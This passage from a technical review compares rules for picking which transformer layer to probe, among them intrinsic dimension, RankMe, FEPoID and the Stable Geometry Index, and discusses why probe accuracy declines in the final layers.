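Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of using ID to choose a layer in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, but they recommended nearly the opposite, a layer where ID reaches a local minimum after its first peak. They studied ESM-2, a family of models trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and Image GPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel.

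In the largest ESM-2 model they tested, with 3 billion parameters, ID rose to about 32 in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch, and rose again at the end. To measure useful content, they checked what share of each protein's ten nearest neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives. This share climbed during the ID peak, reached about 0.8 in the low-ID stretch and fell to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In the two larger Image GPT models, neighbouring images were most likely to show the same kind of object about 40% of the way through the network, where ID had a local minimum of 22.

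During ESM-2's training, the peak also formed before the low stretch, which developed mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Valeriani and colleagues see the expansion as preparation for the compression that follows. In their early tests on two language models, GPT-2-XL did not show a second peak like the one in Image GPT. Llama 2 70B had three peaks, and neighbours shared a sentiment label most often at the first local minimum of ID, consistent with the recommendation.

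Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and evaluated each layer by nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained classifiers. The choice between neighbours and classifiers could matter a great deal. Suppose that two classes lie 4 standard deviations apart in one direction, and that the vectors vary equally within each class in $d$ directions. The average squared distance between two vectors is $2d$ within a class and $2d + 16$ between classes. For $d = 5$, these distances are 10 and 26, so near neighbours usually belong to the same class. For $d = 500$, they are 1,000 and 1,016, so a vector's nearest neighbours will often belong to the other class. A linear probe with enough training data can give the other directions little weight and reach 98% accuracy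 in both cases.

Nearest-neighbour tests therefore penalise high ID in a way that probes do not. The two studies agree on more than their recommendations suggest, since in both the useful information builds up during the first peak and remains available for some layers afterwards. Neither study shows that having more dimensions makes the information useful.

### The first effective peak

Wang and colleagues found two peaks in many of their ID curves for question answering, one in the middle layers and one closer to the output. The later peak was often higher, whereas in the curves of Cheng and colleagues it was usually lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the middle peak to abstract meaning, which helps to detect hallucinations, and the later one to surface detail that the model brings back as it prepares to predict the next token. Their rule, FEPoID, is therefore designed to find the earlier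 peak.

Let $d_\ell$ be the ID at layer $\ell$ of a network with $L$ layers, and let $w$ be the number of layers to look ahead. The procedure is:

1. List every local maximum of the ID curve, from the input towards the output.
2. For each one, look at the next $w$ layers, or as many as remain. Discard the peak if ID rises at every step from layer $\ell+1$ to the end of this window and finishes above $d_\ell$.
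3. Choose the earliest peak that survives. If none does, choose the earliest peak of all.

Take a network with ten layers and set $w = 3$:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 8 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 21 | 24 |

Layer 2 is a local maximum with an ID of 12, but the next three values are 11, 13 and 18. The procedure discards layer 2 because these values rise at every step and end above 12. The next local maximum is layer 5, with an ID of 18. The three values after it are 16, 14 and 15, which neither rise at every step nor end above 18, so FEPoID chooses layer 5. The rule that takes the highest ID would choose layer 10.

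A longer window makes peaks harder to discard, because a single dip anywhere in it is enough to keep them. With $w = 4$, the values after layer 2 are 11, 13, 18 and 16. The drop from 18 to 16 breaks the run of increases, so layer 2 remains a candidate and is chosen. The same happens for every larger window. Wang and colleagues set $w$ to 7 for their larger models, so they discard a peak only if ID climbs for six steps in a row after the first drop. They report that their results change little with $w$. This is reassuring, but it could also mean that the first local maximum would often have worked just as well.

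Two other studies give some support to Wang and colleagues' account of the late peak. Cheng and colleagues found that probes got better at recognising individual words after the middle peak. Rizwan and colleagues likewise found that token identity partly recovers after the middle layers, though it fades again near the output, where the account would predict the most surface detail. Wang and colleagues' own probes cover only layers within three of the selected one, so they provide little evidence about the late peak.

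Osman and colleagues suggest that ID could also rise in the last layers just because it starts comparing texts with different final words. In their experiments, a vector's neighbours in the early and middle layers came from texts that ended in the same word. In the last layers of Qwen3-8B, only about 20% to 40% of neighbours did when the set of texts had many different final words.

But a mixture of final words can't be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues moved the readout to the end of the first sentence, it fell on a full stop for most answers. In six of the ten model-dataset combinations, the highest ID was still at a different layer from the one FEPoID selected. If the late peak does come from surface detail, that detail must concern the words the model is about to produce more than the word it has just read.

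### Does capacity explain accuracy?

If capacity determined how well a probe does, the layer with the highest ID should be among the best. But with the last generated token as the readout, that layer often detected worse than the lower-ID layer FEPoID chose. The two layers differed on eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and the highest-ID layer had the lower AUROC on all eight.

FEPoID's better choices are not strong evidence for the capacity hypothesis, because the rule makes very little use of the amount of capacity. If the last two layers in the example had IDs of 210 and 240 instead of 21 and 24, FEPoID would still choose layer 5, although the capacity hypothesis implies that a difference this large should make layer 10 the better choice. FEPoID uses ID to detect a stage of processing, and Wang and colleagues justify choosing that stage because the layer contains abstract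 meaning. If they are right about why FEPoID works, its success supports the first hypothesis, that intermediate layers contain rich semantic information, at least as much as the capacity hypothesis.

If only *effective* capacity counts, and surface detail doesn't qualify because it is useless for detecting hallucinations, then the hypothesis says that a good layer has many dimensions that suit the task. This brings it close to the second hypothesis. ID can't measure this kind of capacity because it ignores the labels. For example, adding independent random noise to the vectors in 50 unused directions would raise their ID, but it could only make probing harder.

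The hypothesis does better in one test on images. Wang and colleagues trained probes on every layer of a vision transformer, using small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy rose steadily and was highest at the last layer, while ID peaked one layer earlier. High ID and high accuracy do go together here, but any other quantity that increases with depth would also correlate with accuracy.

No published experiment appears to change ID alone and measure the effect on the accuracy curve. Cheng and colleagues propose restricting the dimension of particular layers while the model processes text. An easier test would compress the stored vectors of a high-ID layer into fewer and fewer directions, without changing the model, and train a new probe each time. If accuracy stayed high until only a handful of directions remained, the probe would not have needed most of the layer's capacity.

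### Compressed and high-dimensional at once

The middle layers are compressed under the third hypothesis and high-dimensional under the fourth, but a layer can be both. In Llama 3 8B, prompt entropy is close to zero from the first layer until near the output, and the ID peak lies within that range. The two measures don't conflict because they compare different vectors and quantify different properties.

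| Measure | Vectors it compares | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt entropy | All the tokens of one prompt | Linear directions, weighted by squared length |
| RankMe | One vector per input | Linear directions across the whole dataset |
| ID | One vector per input | Independent directions between close neighbours |

Prompt entropy can be low when ID is high. If 10,000 prompts each have one enormous first token and ten ordinary ones, as in the massive-activation example in the previous section, the entropy of every prompt is about 0.01 nats, which looks like extreme compression. But ID is still 20 if the last token's vector varies in 20 independent ways across prompts. The reverse is also possible. In 10,000 copies of a single prompt whose token vectors are all perpendicular and equally long, every copy has the maximum entropy, but ID is 0 because the last-token vector is always the same.

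ID and RankMe can also disagree about the same vectors. Suppose that each vector depends on a single angle $t$:

$$(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 25t, \sin 25t)$$

As $t$ runs around the circle, the vectors trace a closed curve, so ID is 1. But the curve bends through all 50 coordinates and varies equally in each, so RankMe is 50. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), a neuroscience review, calls the local count *intrinsic* dimensionality and the global one *embedding* dimensionality. Stretching one direction, as in the earlier example with the matrix $A$, makes the two measures disagree the other way, because it lowers RankMe and leaves ID unchanged.

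In trained language models, the choice between local and linear counts may matter less than the choice of vectors. The brain-scan study found similar correlations for both kinds of count in most of its models. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) uses a purely linear method and also finds that the feed-forward blocks' additions to the residual stream spread over more directions in the middle layers of all six models it covers. The apparent contradiction arises mainly because one measurement compares the tokens of one prompt and the other compares different inputs.

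This reconciles the measurements but only partly reconciles the explanations. Compression helps a probe when texts vary in fewer irrelevant ways, whereas a high ID means that texts vary in more ways overall. Both explanations can hold only if the middle layers lose some kinds of variation and gain more of others. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this exchange. As ID rose, sentence length and individual words became harder to read from the hidden states, while grammar and meaning became easier. Prompt entropy and ID can't show this exchange, because prompt entropy doesn't compare texts and ID gives only a total. Finding out what a layer has gained and lost requires probes for each kind of information.

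## The measures compared on the same tasks

Two studies have tested several of these measures side by side, and their rankings differ. Wang and colleagues used seven rules to pick a layer for detecting hallucinations in decoders, and RankMe was among the worst. Batra and colleagues tried a dozen rules on classification and similarity tasks in small encoders, and RankMe was the best single measure. Picking the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension (ID) worked moderately well for detecting hallucinations, but on the encoders it did worse than using the last layer.

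### Seven rules for hallucination detection

Wang and colleagues tested five decoders: LLaMA-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and two LLaMA models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Three of their five question-answering datasets (CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA) supply a passage with each question. For the other two, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the model has to answer from memory. They also used two summarisation datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and HaluEval, where the probe has to detect incorrect summaries. Each probe was an MLP trained on about 9,000 examples (7,200 for HaluEval).

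The table gives the mean probe AUROC on the layers each rule picked for the two instruction-tuned models. All probes read the last generated token.

| Rule | LLaMA 8B, questions | Mistral 7B, questions | LLaMA 8B, summaries | Mistral 7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
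| Highest relative gradient norm (RGN) | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Highest gradient signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |
| Highest ID | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the earlier measures picks good layers consistently and that FEPoID does. The evidence against RankMe, RGN and SNR is strong, but the question-answering results hardly distinguish FEPoID from validation loss. Their scores differ by less than 0.001 on LLaMA 8B and by 0.007 on Mistral, and validation loss is slightly ahead on the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA (0.711 against 0.706). Across the 25 combinations of model and question-answering dataset, the layer picked by FEPoID scored higher in 11, the layer picked by validation loss scored higher in 7, and the scores were identical in the other 7, presumably because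 both measures picked the same layer.

The measures differ more clearly on summarisation. FEPoID had the highest score on both datasets for both models, and on Mistral it beat validation loss by 0.060. If correct and incorrect summaries are about equally common, 800 to 1,000 validation examples should usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Validation loss may therefore have scored lower because log loss can favour a different layer from AUROC. Choosing the layer with the highest validation AUROC would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues don't report that rule.

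The summarisation results may also be the fairest test of FEPoID, because Wang and colleagues designed the rule after examining ID curves for the question-answering datasets. In their abstract on the ICML website, they mention only two architectures and five datasets, which suggests that they added the summarisation experiments after settling on the rule.

FEPoID doesn't need labels, but this is little help here because training the final probe still requires thousands of labelled answers. It doesn't save much computing time either. In Wang and colleagues' timings, training a probe on all 32 layers of LLaMA 8B and computing the validation losses took about 30 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for computing ID, although they call evaluating every layer impractical.

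### How close the rules come to the oracle

Wang and colleagues report the last-layer and oracle scores only in charts, without numbers. In these charts, FEPoID does better than the last layer and comes close to the oracle.

The published scores do set a lower limit on the oracle's score, because on each dataset the oracle layer scores at least as high as the best of the seven layers picked. Averaged over the question-answering datasets, the oracle's AUROC is at least 0.732 for LLaMA 8B and 0.854 for Mistral. This puts RankMe's oracle gap at 0.046 or more for LLaMA and 0.114 or more for Mistral, so the layer with the most diverse vectors was often a bad choice. FEPoID isn't always close to the oracle either. On TriviaQA, the LLaMA layer it picked scored 0.752, while the layer picked by validation loss scored 0.786.

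Averaged over all five models, curvature comes third on question answering with 0.747, behind FEPoID (0.766) and validation loss (0.764) but well ahead of ID (0.720) and RankMe (0.681). It is hard to tell whether this supports the compression hypothesis, because curvature tends to be lowest in the middle layers, so picking the layer with the lowest curvature may do well just by avoiding both ends of the network. None of their tables includes a rule that always picks the middle layer for comparison.

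### Reading an earlier token

Choosing a better token can help more than choosing a better layer. *First-sentence truncation* cuts an answer at the first full stop that ends a sentence, and the probe reads the hidden state there. Simple text rules find this full stop and skip those in decimals, initials and abbreviations such as "Dr."

| Rule | LLaMA 8B, end of first sentence | Gain over last token | Mistral 7B, end of first sentence | Gain over last token |
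|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 0.821 | 0.135 | 0.752 | 0.013 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.855 | 0.158 | 0.864 | 0.017 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.875 | 0.150 | 0.866 | 0.021 |
| Highest RGN | 0.769 | 0.081 | 0.818 | 0.046 |
| Highest SNR | 0.729 | 0.126 | 0.744 | 0.001 |
| Highest ID | 0.850 | 0.165 | 0.840 | 0.033 |
| FEPoID | 0.875 | 0.150 | 0.869 | 0.016 |

On LLaMA, truncation raised RankMe's AUROC from 0.686 to 0.821, a larger difference than the 0.122 gap between the best and worst rules at the last token. SNR was still the worst rule after truncation, but it scored slightly higher than FEPoID had before truncation. On Mistral, which usually stops after one sentence, the choice of rule matters much more than the choice of token.

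Some of LLaMA's gain may have nothing to do with hidden states. Lexical similarity, a baseline that measures word overlap, doesn't use them, yet its AUROC on LLaMA rose from 0.620 to 0.819. This may be because truncation changes the answer itself. When asked whether two film-makers had the same nationality, LLaMA began with "No" and ended by concluding the answer was yes. The complete answer and its first sentence could easily get different labels, and Wang and colleagues don't state whether they relabelled the truncated answers. If they did, part of the gain could come from cleaner labels.

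They also measured how well the hidden states of correct and false answers separate at the layers FEPoID picks in LLaMA. Fisher separation and the silhouette score both rise when the classes are better separated.

| Dataset | AUROC | Fisher separation | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.671 → 0.858 | 0.0003 → 0.0044 | −0.0007 → 0.0324 |
| SQuAD | 0.638 → 0.890 | 0.0004 → 0.0049 | 0.0006 → 0.0973 |
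| HotpotQA | 0.781 → 0.829 | 0.0009 → 0.0075 | −0.0001 → −0.0011 |
| TriviaQA | 0.752 → 0.878 | 0.0013 → 0.0185 | 0.0059 → 0.1006 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.786 → 0.921 | 0.0016 → 0.0340 | 0.0118 → 0.2605 |

HotpotQA had the smallest gain in AUROC and the smallest proportional increase in Fisher separation, but otherwise the two measures match only loosely. SQuAD gained the most AUROC but ended with only a seventh of PsiLoQA's Fisher separation.

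Truncation raises AUROC by up to 0.25 without changing the transformer, so differences between layers can't explain these gains on their own. A layer may represent truth clearly at the end of the answer and poorly 20 tokens later. Other work on probes also treats the choice of token as a variable. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* reports that detectors depend heavily on which tokens they read and proposes learning which ones to use. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro choose among all combinations of token and layer.

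The token used for the readout also affects how the measures rank. On LLaMA, changing it moved ID from sixth place to fourth and RGN from fourth to sixth.

### A label-free test on small encoders

Batra and colleagues wanted a rule for picking a layer without labels. They tested combinations of 12 encoders, eight datasets, two readouts and two kinds of probe. One combination is missing, which leaves 383. In each, they compared the layer that each rule picked with the last layer.

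| Rule | Gain over the last layer (points) | Picked one of the three best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | +1.20 | 51.7% |
| Effective rank (RankMe) | +0.45 | 42.8% |
| Last layer | 0 | 38.9% |
| Entropy | −0.29 | 39.7% |
| Participation ratio | −0.71 | 40.7% |
| Stable rank | −0.73 | 40.2% |
| ID | −0.90 | 34.7% |
| Oracle | +3.00 | 100% |

RankMe is the only single measure that beats the last layer, but it recovers just 15% of the possible gain. Batra and colleagues report no confidence interval for this gain, so it may partly be luck.

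RankMe, entropy, participation ratio and stable rank all describe how evenly the vectors spread over different directions. They differ in how much weight they give the largest directions. RankMe uses the singular values themselves. The entropy rule probably uses their squares, because with unsquared values it would always pick the same layer as RankMe. The participation ratio gives the largest directions still more weight, and stable rank divides the sum of the squares by the largest square.

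The gains fall in this order, so rules that depend more on the strongest directions do worse. This makes sense for probes because a large component shared by every hidden state reduces the measures based on squares the most but doesn't affect a linear probe.

The entropy here is not prompt entropy, so its poor result is evidence about diversity across a dataset and not about the compression valley.

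### The Stable Geometry Index

The best rule in the table is one that Batra and colleagues designed. The *Stable Geometry Index* gives each layer $\ell$ a score

$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell$$

and picks the layer with the highest total. Before adding the terms, they rescale the underlying measures across the layers of the network.

- **Capacity** is $C = Z(1+Z)$, where $Z$ is the effective rank on a logarithmic scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
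- **Residual** comes from plotting the logarithm of each singular value against the logarithm of its position in the list and fitting a straight line. $R$ is highest at the layer where the line fits worst.
- **Stability** adds three parts. Two are high when the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is low. The third is high when ID is high.
- **Depth** depends only on the layer's position. It is proportional to $d^4(1-d)$, where $d = \ell/L$ and $L$ is the number of layers, so it peaks at 80% of the way through the network.

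The depth term puts the last layer at a considerable disadvantage. In a 12-layer encoder, $P$ is 1 at layer 10, 0.73 at layer 11 and 0 at layer 12, while capacity can contribute at most 2. Without the depth term, the index's gain over the last layer falls from 1.20 to 0.73 points. The main comparison does not include a rule that always picks the layer at 80% depth, so it is unclear how much the depth preference would achieve alone.

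The residual term favours layers whose singular values don't follow a power law, although Batra and colleagues write that the quality of the power-law fit predicts good layers and describe the term in their appendix as rewarding low error. Removing this term reduces the gain to 0.72 points.

Stability matters least, with a gain of 0.94 points when it is left out. There is also some reason to doubt what it measures. In image models, Arputharaj and colleagues found that the condition number predicted a linear probe's accuracy but not a nearest-neighbour classifier's, and concluded that it mostly reflected how the probe was fitted. The stability term also rewards high ID, although lower ID went with higher accuracy in their study.

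Without capacity, the index's average gain falls to 0.00, even though it still picks one of the three best layers 45.4% of the time. This seems to support the hypothesis that good layers have rich, diverse vectors.

A second result from Batra and colleagues makes that reading doubtful. If the last layer did worse because its vectors used fewer directions, the capacity term should usually be higher at the oracle layer. On average, it was 0.15 higher there than at the last layer for classification, but 0.22 lower for sentence pairs and 0.72 lower for sentence similarity. The average over all 383 groups was about 0.10 lower. Effective rank may help the index avoid bad layers without explaining why the best layer beats the last one.

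### How far the index generalises

Batra and colleagues stress that the index has no fitted coefficients, but the choice of the fourth power, the square and the factor $(1+Z)$ can also fit the formula to a dataset. To defend these choices, they compare the index with ten variants on the same 383 groups that provide the main result, and all ten do worse. They describe no separate set of models or datasets for choosing the formula, so the gain of 1.20 points is probably somewhat too high.

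The confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.54 points is probably also too narrow, because it treats the groups as independent. The index uses only the hidden states, so it picks the same layer for the linear and MLP probes. If the four groups for each pair of model and dataset always had the same gain, the interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly 0.5 to 1.9. This wider interval would still be above zero, but it doesn't account for the small number of models, which is only 12.

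Models outside the 383 groups are a better check of the index. It gained 6.51 points on encoder-decoders and 2.33 on sentence transformers. On larger models, it gained 5.11 points for DeBERTa-v3-large, 4.96 for the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and 2.78 for XLM-RoBERTa-large. These results are encouraging, although the larger models were each tested on only two or three datasets.

For decoders, the index gained 0.11 points out of a possible 1.60. This isn't strong evidence that the index fails on decoders, because their accuracy curves are nearly flat and the CLS readout doesn't suit them. On Qwen3.5-4B, the index gained 0.89 points out of a possible 3.79, but over only six comparisons. The index therefore has little support on the kind of model that Wang and colleagues studied.

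The benefit is uneven even among encoders. The groups that average all token vectors make up a quarter of the total but account for about half of the index's overall gain.

### Selection with labels

Batra and colleagues also compared their index with a weighted average of all the layers, learned from labels. On the groups with a CLS readout, the index beat the average by 1.41 points. But the average scored 0.83 points below the last layer, so it was a weak baseline. The more natural comparison would be to train a probe on each layer and choose the best layer using validation data.

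Three of the same researchers had already developed LOES, a method that uses labels to choose several layers and then joins their vectors end to end (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*). LOES scores each layer by how well a linear predictor fits the labels, with a bonus for vectors that spread evenly over many directions, and picks the highest-scoring layer. It then removes from each remaining layer whatever the chosen layer captures, adds the layer that best predicts the remaining errors, and repeats these steps until it has three or four layers.

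They compared LOES with picking four layers by entropy, curvature or ID. The table gives the average accuracy over seven text-classification datasets.

| Layers used | ModernBERT | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 54.3% | 67.6% |
| Last four | 56.3% | 71.0% |
| Four by entropy | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Four by curvature | 55.7% | 72.1% |
| Four by ID | 61.2% | 71.9% |
| Four by LOES | 64.9% | 73.3% |

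(Two of these averages, for entropy on ModernBERT and the last four layers of BERT-large, differ from the published 61.07% and 70.11%, which don't match the individual scores.)

Curvature was the worst of the three measures on ModernBERT and the best on BERT-large, so a good result for curvature on one model says little about the next. Four layers chosen at random also did better than any of the three measures on both datasets where the comparison is possible. On one of them, sorting requests to a voice assistant by scenario, the random layers reached 77.5% with ModernBERT, compared with 74.6% for entropy, 73.7% for ID and 61.4% for curvature. The last layer alone reached 62.8%. Most of the improvement over the last layer therefore came from joining several layers, and little of it from choosing them well. (The random result may come from a single draw, since three random layers did worse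 than two.)

Choosing layers by their probe accuracy worked at least as well as LOES. After five rounds of training per probe, the four layers with the most accurate probes reached 78.8% on the same dataset, compared with 78.5% for LOES. However, LOES was about 160 times faster.

Labels also seem to help in hallucination detection. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that choosing layers by cross-validation is the only strategy that consistently matches or beats the best single layer. Cross-validation trains probes on some of the labelled examples and tests them on the rest. Ranking layers by Cohen's d, the distance between the class means in standard deviations, worked less well. Class separation could plausibly explain the gain from truncation, but it isn't necessarily a good way to choose a layer.

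### Why the rankings differ

The two main studies differ in almost everything that could affect a measure. Wang and colleagues compared the rules with one another, while Batra and colleagues compared each rule with the last layer. An encoder's last layer is often a good choice, so a rule can lose to it and still pick reasonable layers. Wang and colleagues don't give numerical last-layer scores, so it is unclear how far their weaker rules beat or trail the last layer. The studies therefore conflict only on how the measures rank.

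The readout probably explains part of it. The varied final words of LLaMA's cut-off answers can raise RankMe without helping the probe. Half of the encoder groups use the CLS vector instead, where this can't happen, so RankMe should predict probe performance better there. But the readout can't explain all of it, because Mistral usually ends its answers properly, and RankMe was still the second-worst rule on it after truncation.

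The number of classes may also matter. Detecting a false answer requires only one distinction, so a single direction can be enough. Banking77, one of the encoder datasets, has 77 kinds of customer question, which are easier to tell apart when the vectors vary in many directions. This would fit the results for the capacity term, which was higher at the oracle layer for classification but lower for sentence pairs, which have only two or three classes. If so, the richness hypothesis would apply only to tasks that need many distinctions.

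The two studies also estimated ID from different amounts of data. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 answers per question-answering dataset, while Batra and colleagues used a 10% sample of each dataset. Sample size affects the scale at which TwoNN measures ID. Batra and colleagues also tested only the highest ID. The first lasting peak might do better in encoders too, but neither study shows this.

Even so, choosing the layer with the highest ID does much worse than the best available rule in both studies, which used different models, tasks and readouts. This counts against the simple version of the capacity hypothesis, in which more dimensions mean a better layer. There is much less evidence on compression, because only Wang and colleagues tested curvature and neither study used prompt entropy to pick a layer.

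The comparison provides little support for the hypothesis of task-aligned features, because validation loss was almost certain to succeed on question answering. Batra and colleagues did not test validation loss or the gradient measures.

An experiment could separate these causes by changing one at a time. Running all seven rules on LLaMA for both topic classification and hallucination detection, with the same readout, would isolate the effect of the task. Repeating topic classification on BERT would show how much depends on the type of model.

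## Why accuracy falls in the last layers

The four hypotheses all describe strengths of the middle layers, but a middle layer with no special strengths would still beat the final one if the last few layers made the hidden states harder to probe. Skean and colleagues mention this possibility when they write that the last layer can become "overly specialized to the pretraining objective". For most language models, that objective is to predict the next token, which is rarely what a probe has to predict.

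### How the objective could hide a feature

The unembedding matrix gives one reason to expect specialisation. In LLaMA-3.1-8B it has about 128,000 rows, one per vocabulary entry, but only 4,096 columns, so almost any change to the final hidden state raises some token scores and lowers others. Suppose layer 15 contains a component that marks a film review as negative. It does no harm there, because later layers can still cancel it. If it reaches the output, it shifts thousands of token scores, so training favours cancelling it unless the shift improves the prediction.

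The last layers can also hide a feature without cancelling it. Suppose two classes are centered at +1 and −1 along some direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, so that a linear probe gets 84% of texts right. If the last layers add unrelated information about the next token along the same direction, with a variance of 3, the standard deviation rises to 2 and accuracy falls to 69%. Added information doesn't always lower accuracy, because a probe could subtract it if it also appeared in other directions.

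This explanation predates the list of four hypotheses. In 2019, Voita, Sennrich and Titov trained transformers on different objectives and compared them. In the model trained to predict the next word, the hidden states lost information about the input words with depth and gained information about the next word. In the model trained to fill in hidden words, the hidden states first lost some information about each word's identity while taking in context, then recovered it near the output, where the model has to predict that word.

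Researchers often train an image encoder with a few extra layers on top and then cut those layers off, because the layers below transfer better to other tasks. *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes et al., 2023) attributes the benefit largely to a mismatch between the training task and the later task, and finds that the best place to cut varies with the training setup, the data and the task. Probing layer 20 of a 32-layer language model is equivalent to cutting off the top 12 layers.

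### Probing and decoding the same questions

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared what a probe can read from each layer with what the model could output from that layer. To find the output, they used the *logit lens*, which multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the unembedding matrix as if the state came from the final layer.

On encyclopedia text, the decoded predictions improved through the final layer. Their *perplexity* fell from over 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the last. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In several models, the sharpest gains came in the last 15% of the layers.

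On ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, the accuracy of decoded answers in sufficiently large models stayed roughly flat until 40% to 60% of the way through the network and then rose sharply. Linear probes peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through and did worse after that. In some layers, then, the model's own answers improve while a probe's answers get worse.

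This fits the specialisation account well, but the two methods also differ in a way unrelated to the objective. Probing learns new weights for each layer, whereas the logit lens always uses a matrix fitted to the last one. The flat first half of the decoding curve could therefore mean that the middle layers already contain the answer, but in different coordinates from the last layer. The *tuned lens* is a fairer version that learns a correction for each layer and applies it before decoding.

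Probe accuracy falls in the last layers even though the model answers best from its final layer, so the states there almost certainly contain the relevant information. One possible cause is that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the same learning rate for every layer's probe. The vectors of ordinary tokens start to grow at around 40% to 60% of depth and grow sharply near the end, so this rate may work poorly for the late layers. Rescaling every layer's vectors to the same average length before training the probes would show how much of the fall remains.

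### The generalization ridge

The last layers may also specialise in the model's training data. Chang, Deng and Chen tested this with an artificial task in *The Generalization Ridge* (2025). They trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer decoder, on sequences of ten elements such as "S1_N42". The number after N is random, while the number after S follows an arithmetic progression that wraps around at 13. For example, a sequence that starts at 1 and goes up in steps of 2 runs 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 0, 2, 4, and the model has to predict the last number, 6. To test the model on shifted data, they used progressions that wrap around at other numbers between 5 and 25.

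The table gives the accuracy of answers decoded after each of the last five layers and the estimated mutual information between the hidden state and the correct answer.

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, wraps at 13 | Accuracy, wraps elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 1.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

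From layer 10 to layer 12, accuracy rises by 40 points on the kind of sequence the model trained on and falls by 7 points on the other kinds. Chang and colleagues call the peak in information the *generalization ridge* and attribute the decline after it to memorisation.

The accuracies support this better than the information estimates do. At layer 12 the estimate is close to zero, yet the model gets 93% of the familiar sequences right. With 13 equally likely answers, that accuracy requires at least about 2.1 nats of mutual information. The estimate probably falls because it depends on how similar the vectors are. If the vectors all point in nearly the same direction, the estimate is near zero even when small differences between them still identify the answer.

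Memorisation doesn't explain the top of the table either. An answer decoded at layer 8 is right 35% of the time on unfamiliar sequences but almost never on familiar ones. The output matrix may be a poor fit for the middle layers, as it may be on ARC Easy.

Chang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They froze all of a model's weights and learned only one multiplier per layer, which scales what that layer adds to the residual stream. When they trained the multipliers on familiar data, the last layers received relatively high values. When they used shifted data instead, the values were lower for the last layers and higher for intermediate layers. For LLaMA 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, training the multipliers on shifted data raised accuracy on such data from 0% to 21.1%. The late layers' contributions therefore seem to hurt the model's own answers when the data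 shift, but Chang and colleagues did not train probes after this intervention.

Attention to the tokens that decide the answer also fell in the later layers of two models. In a small Qwen model, it peaked at 0.23 in layer 17 and was 0.01 in the final layer. In GPT-2 Small, it fell much less, from 0.074 to 0.056.

### Image models as a test of the objective

Image transformers are trained with many different objectives, so comparing them can show whether the objective determines where accuracy peaks. Skean and colleagues probed five of these models on ImageNet-1k, a standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories.

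| Model | Training objective | Where accuracy peaks |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Name the object, from human labels | Final layer |
| BEiT | Reconstruct masked patches | Final layer |
| MAE | Reconstruct masked patches | Final layer |
| DINOv2 | Give altered copies of an image similar vectors | Final layer |
| AIM | Predict the next patch | Intermediate layer |

They conclude that autoregressive training is the main cause. Wang and colleagues' test of a ViT on CIFAR-10 images, described earlier, fits the same pattern.

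Specialisation predicts ViT's result, since naming objects is both the training task and the probing task. The results for BEiT and MAE are harder to explain. Filling in a missing patch seems about as far from naming objects as predicting the next patch, so if a mismatch between objective and task were enough to cause a fall, their accuracy should fall too. MAE may avoid the fall because a separate decoder does the reconstruction and researchers discard it before probing. But they also discard AIM's prediction head, so this can't be the whole difference.

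### Distribution shift

In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) noticed a different problem with the comparison. The four models that did best at the final layer had all been pretrained on data that included ImageNet. The team therefore probed an 86-million-parameter ViT on 11 other datasets, including flowers, pets, sketches and deliberately corrupted photographs.

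Odonnat and colleagues found that the last layers did well on images of flowers. On harder datasets, such as photographs with speckle noise, accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and then fell, although the model and its objective were the same. When they fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset before probing, accuracy rose up to the last layer every time. They conclude that the main cause of the fall is *distribution shift*, a difference between the pretraining data and the data used for probing. The CIFAR-10 result from Wang and colleagues is compatible with this, because Odonnat and colleagues treat CIFAR-10 as one of the milder shifts.

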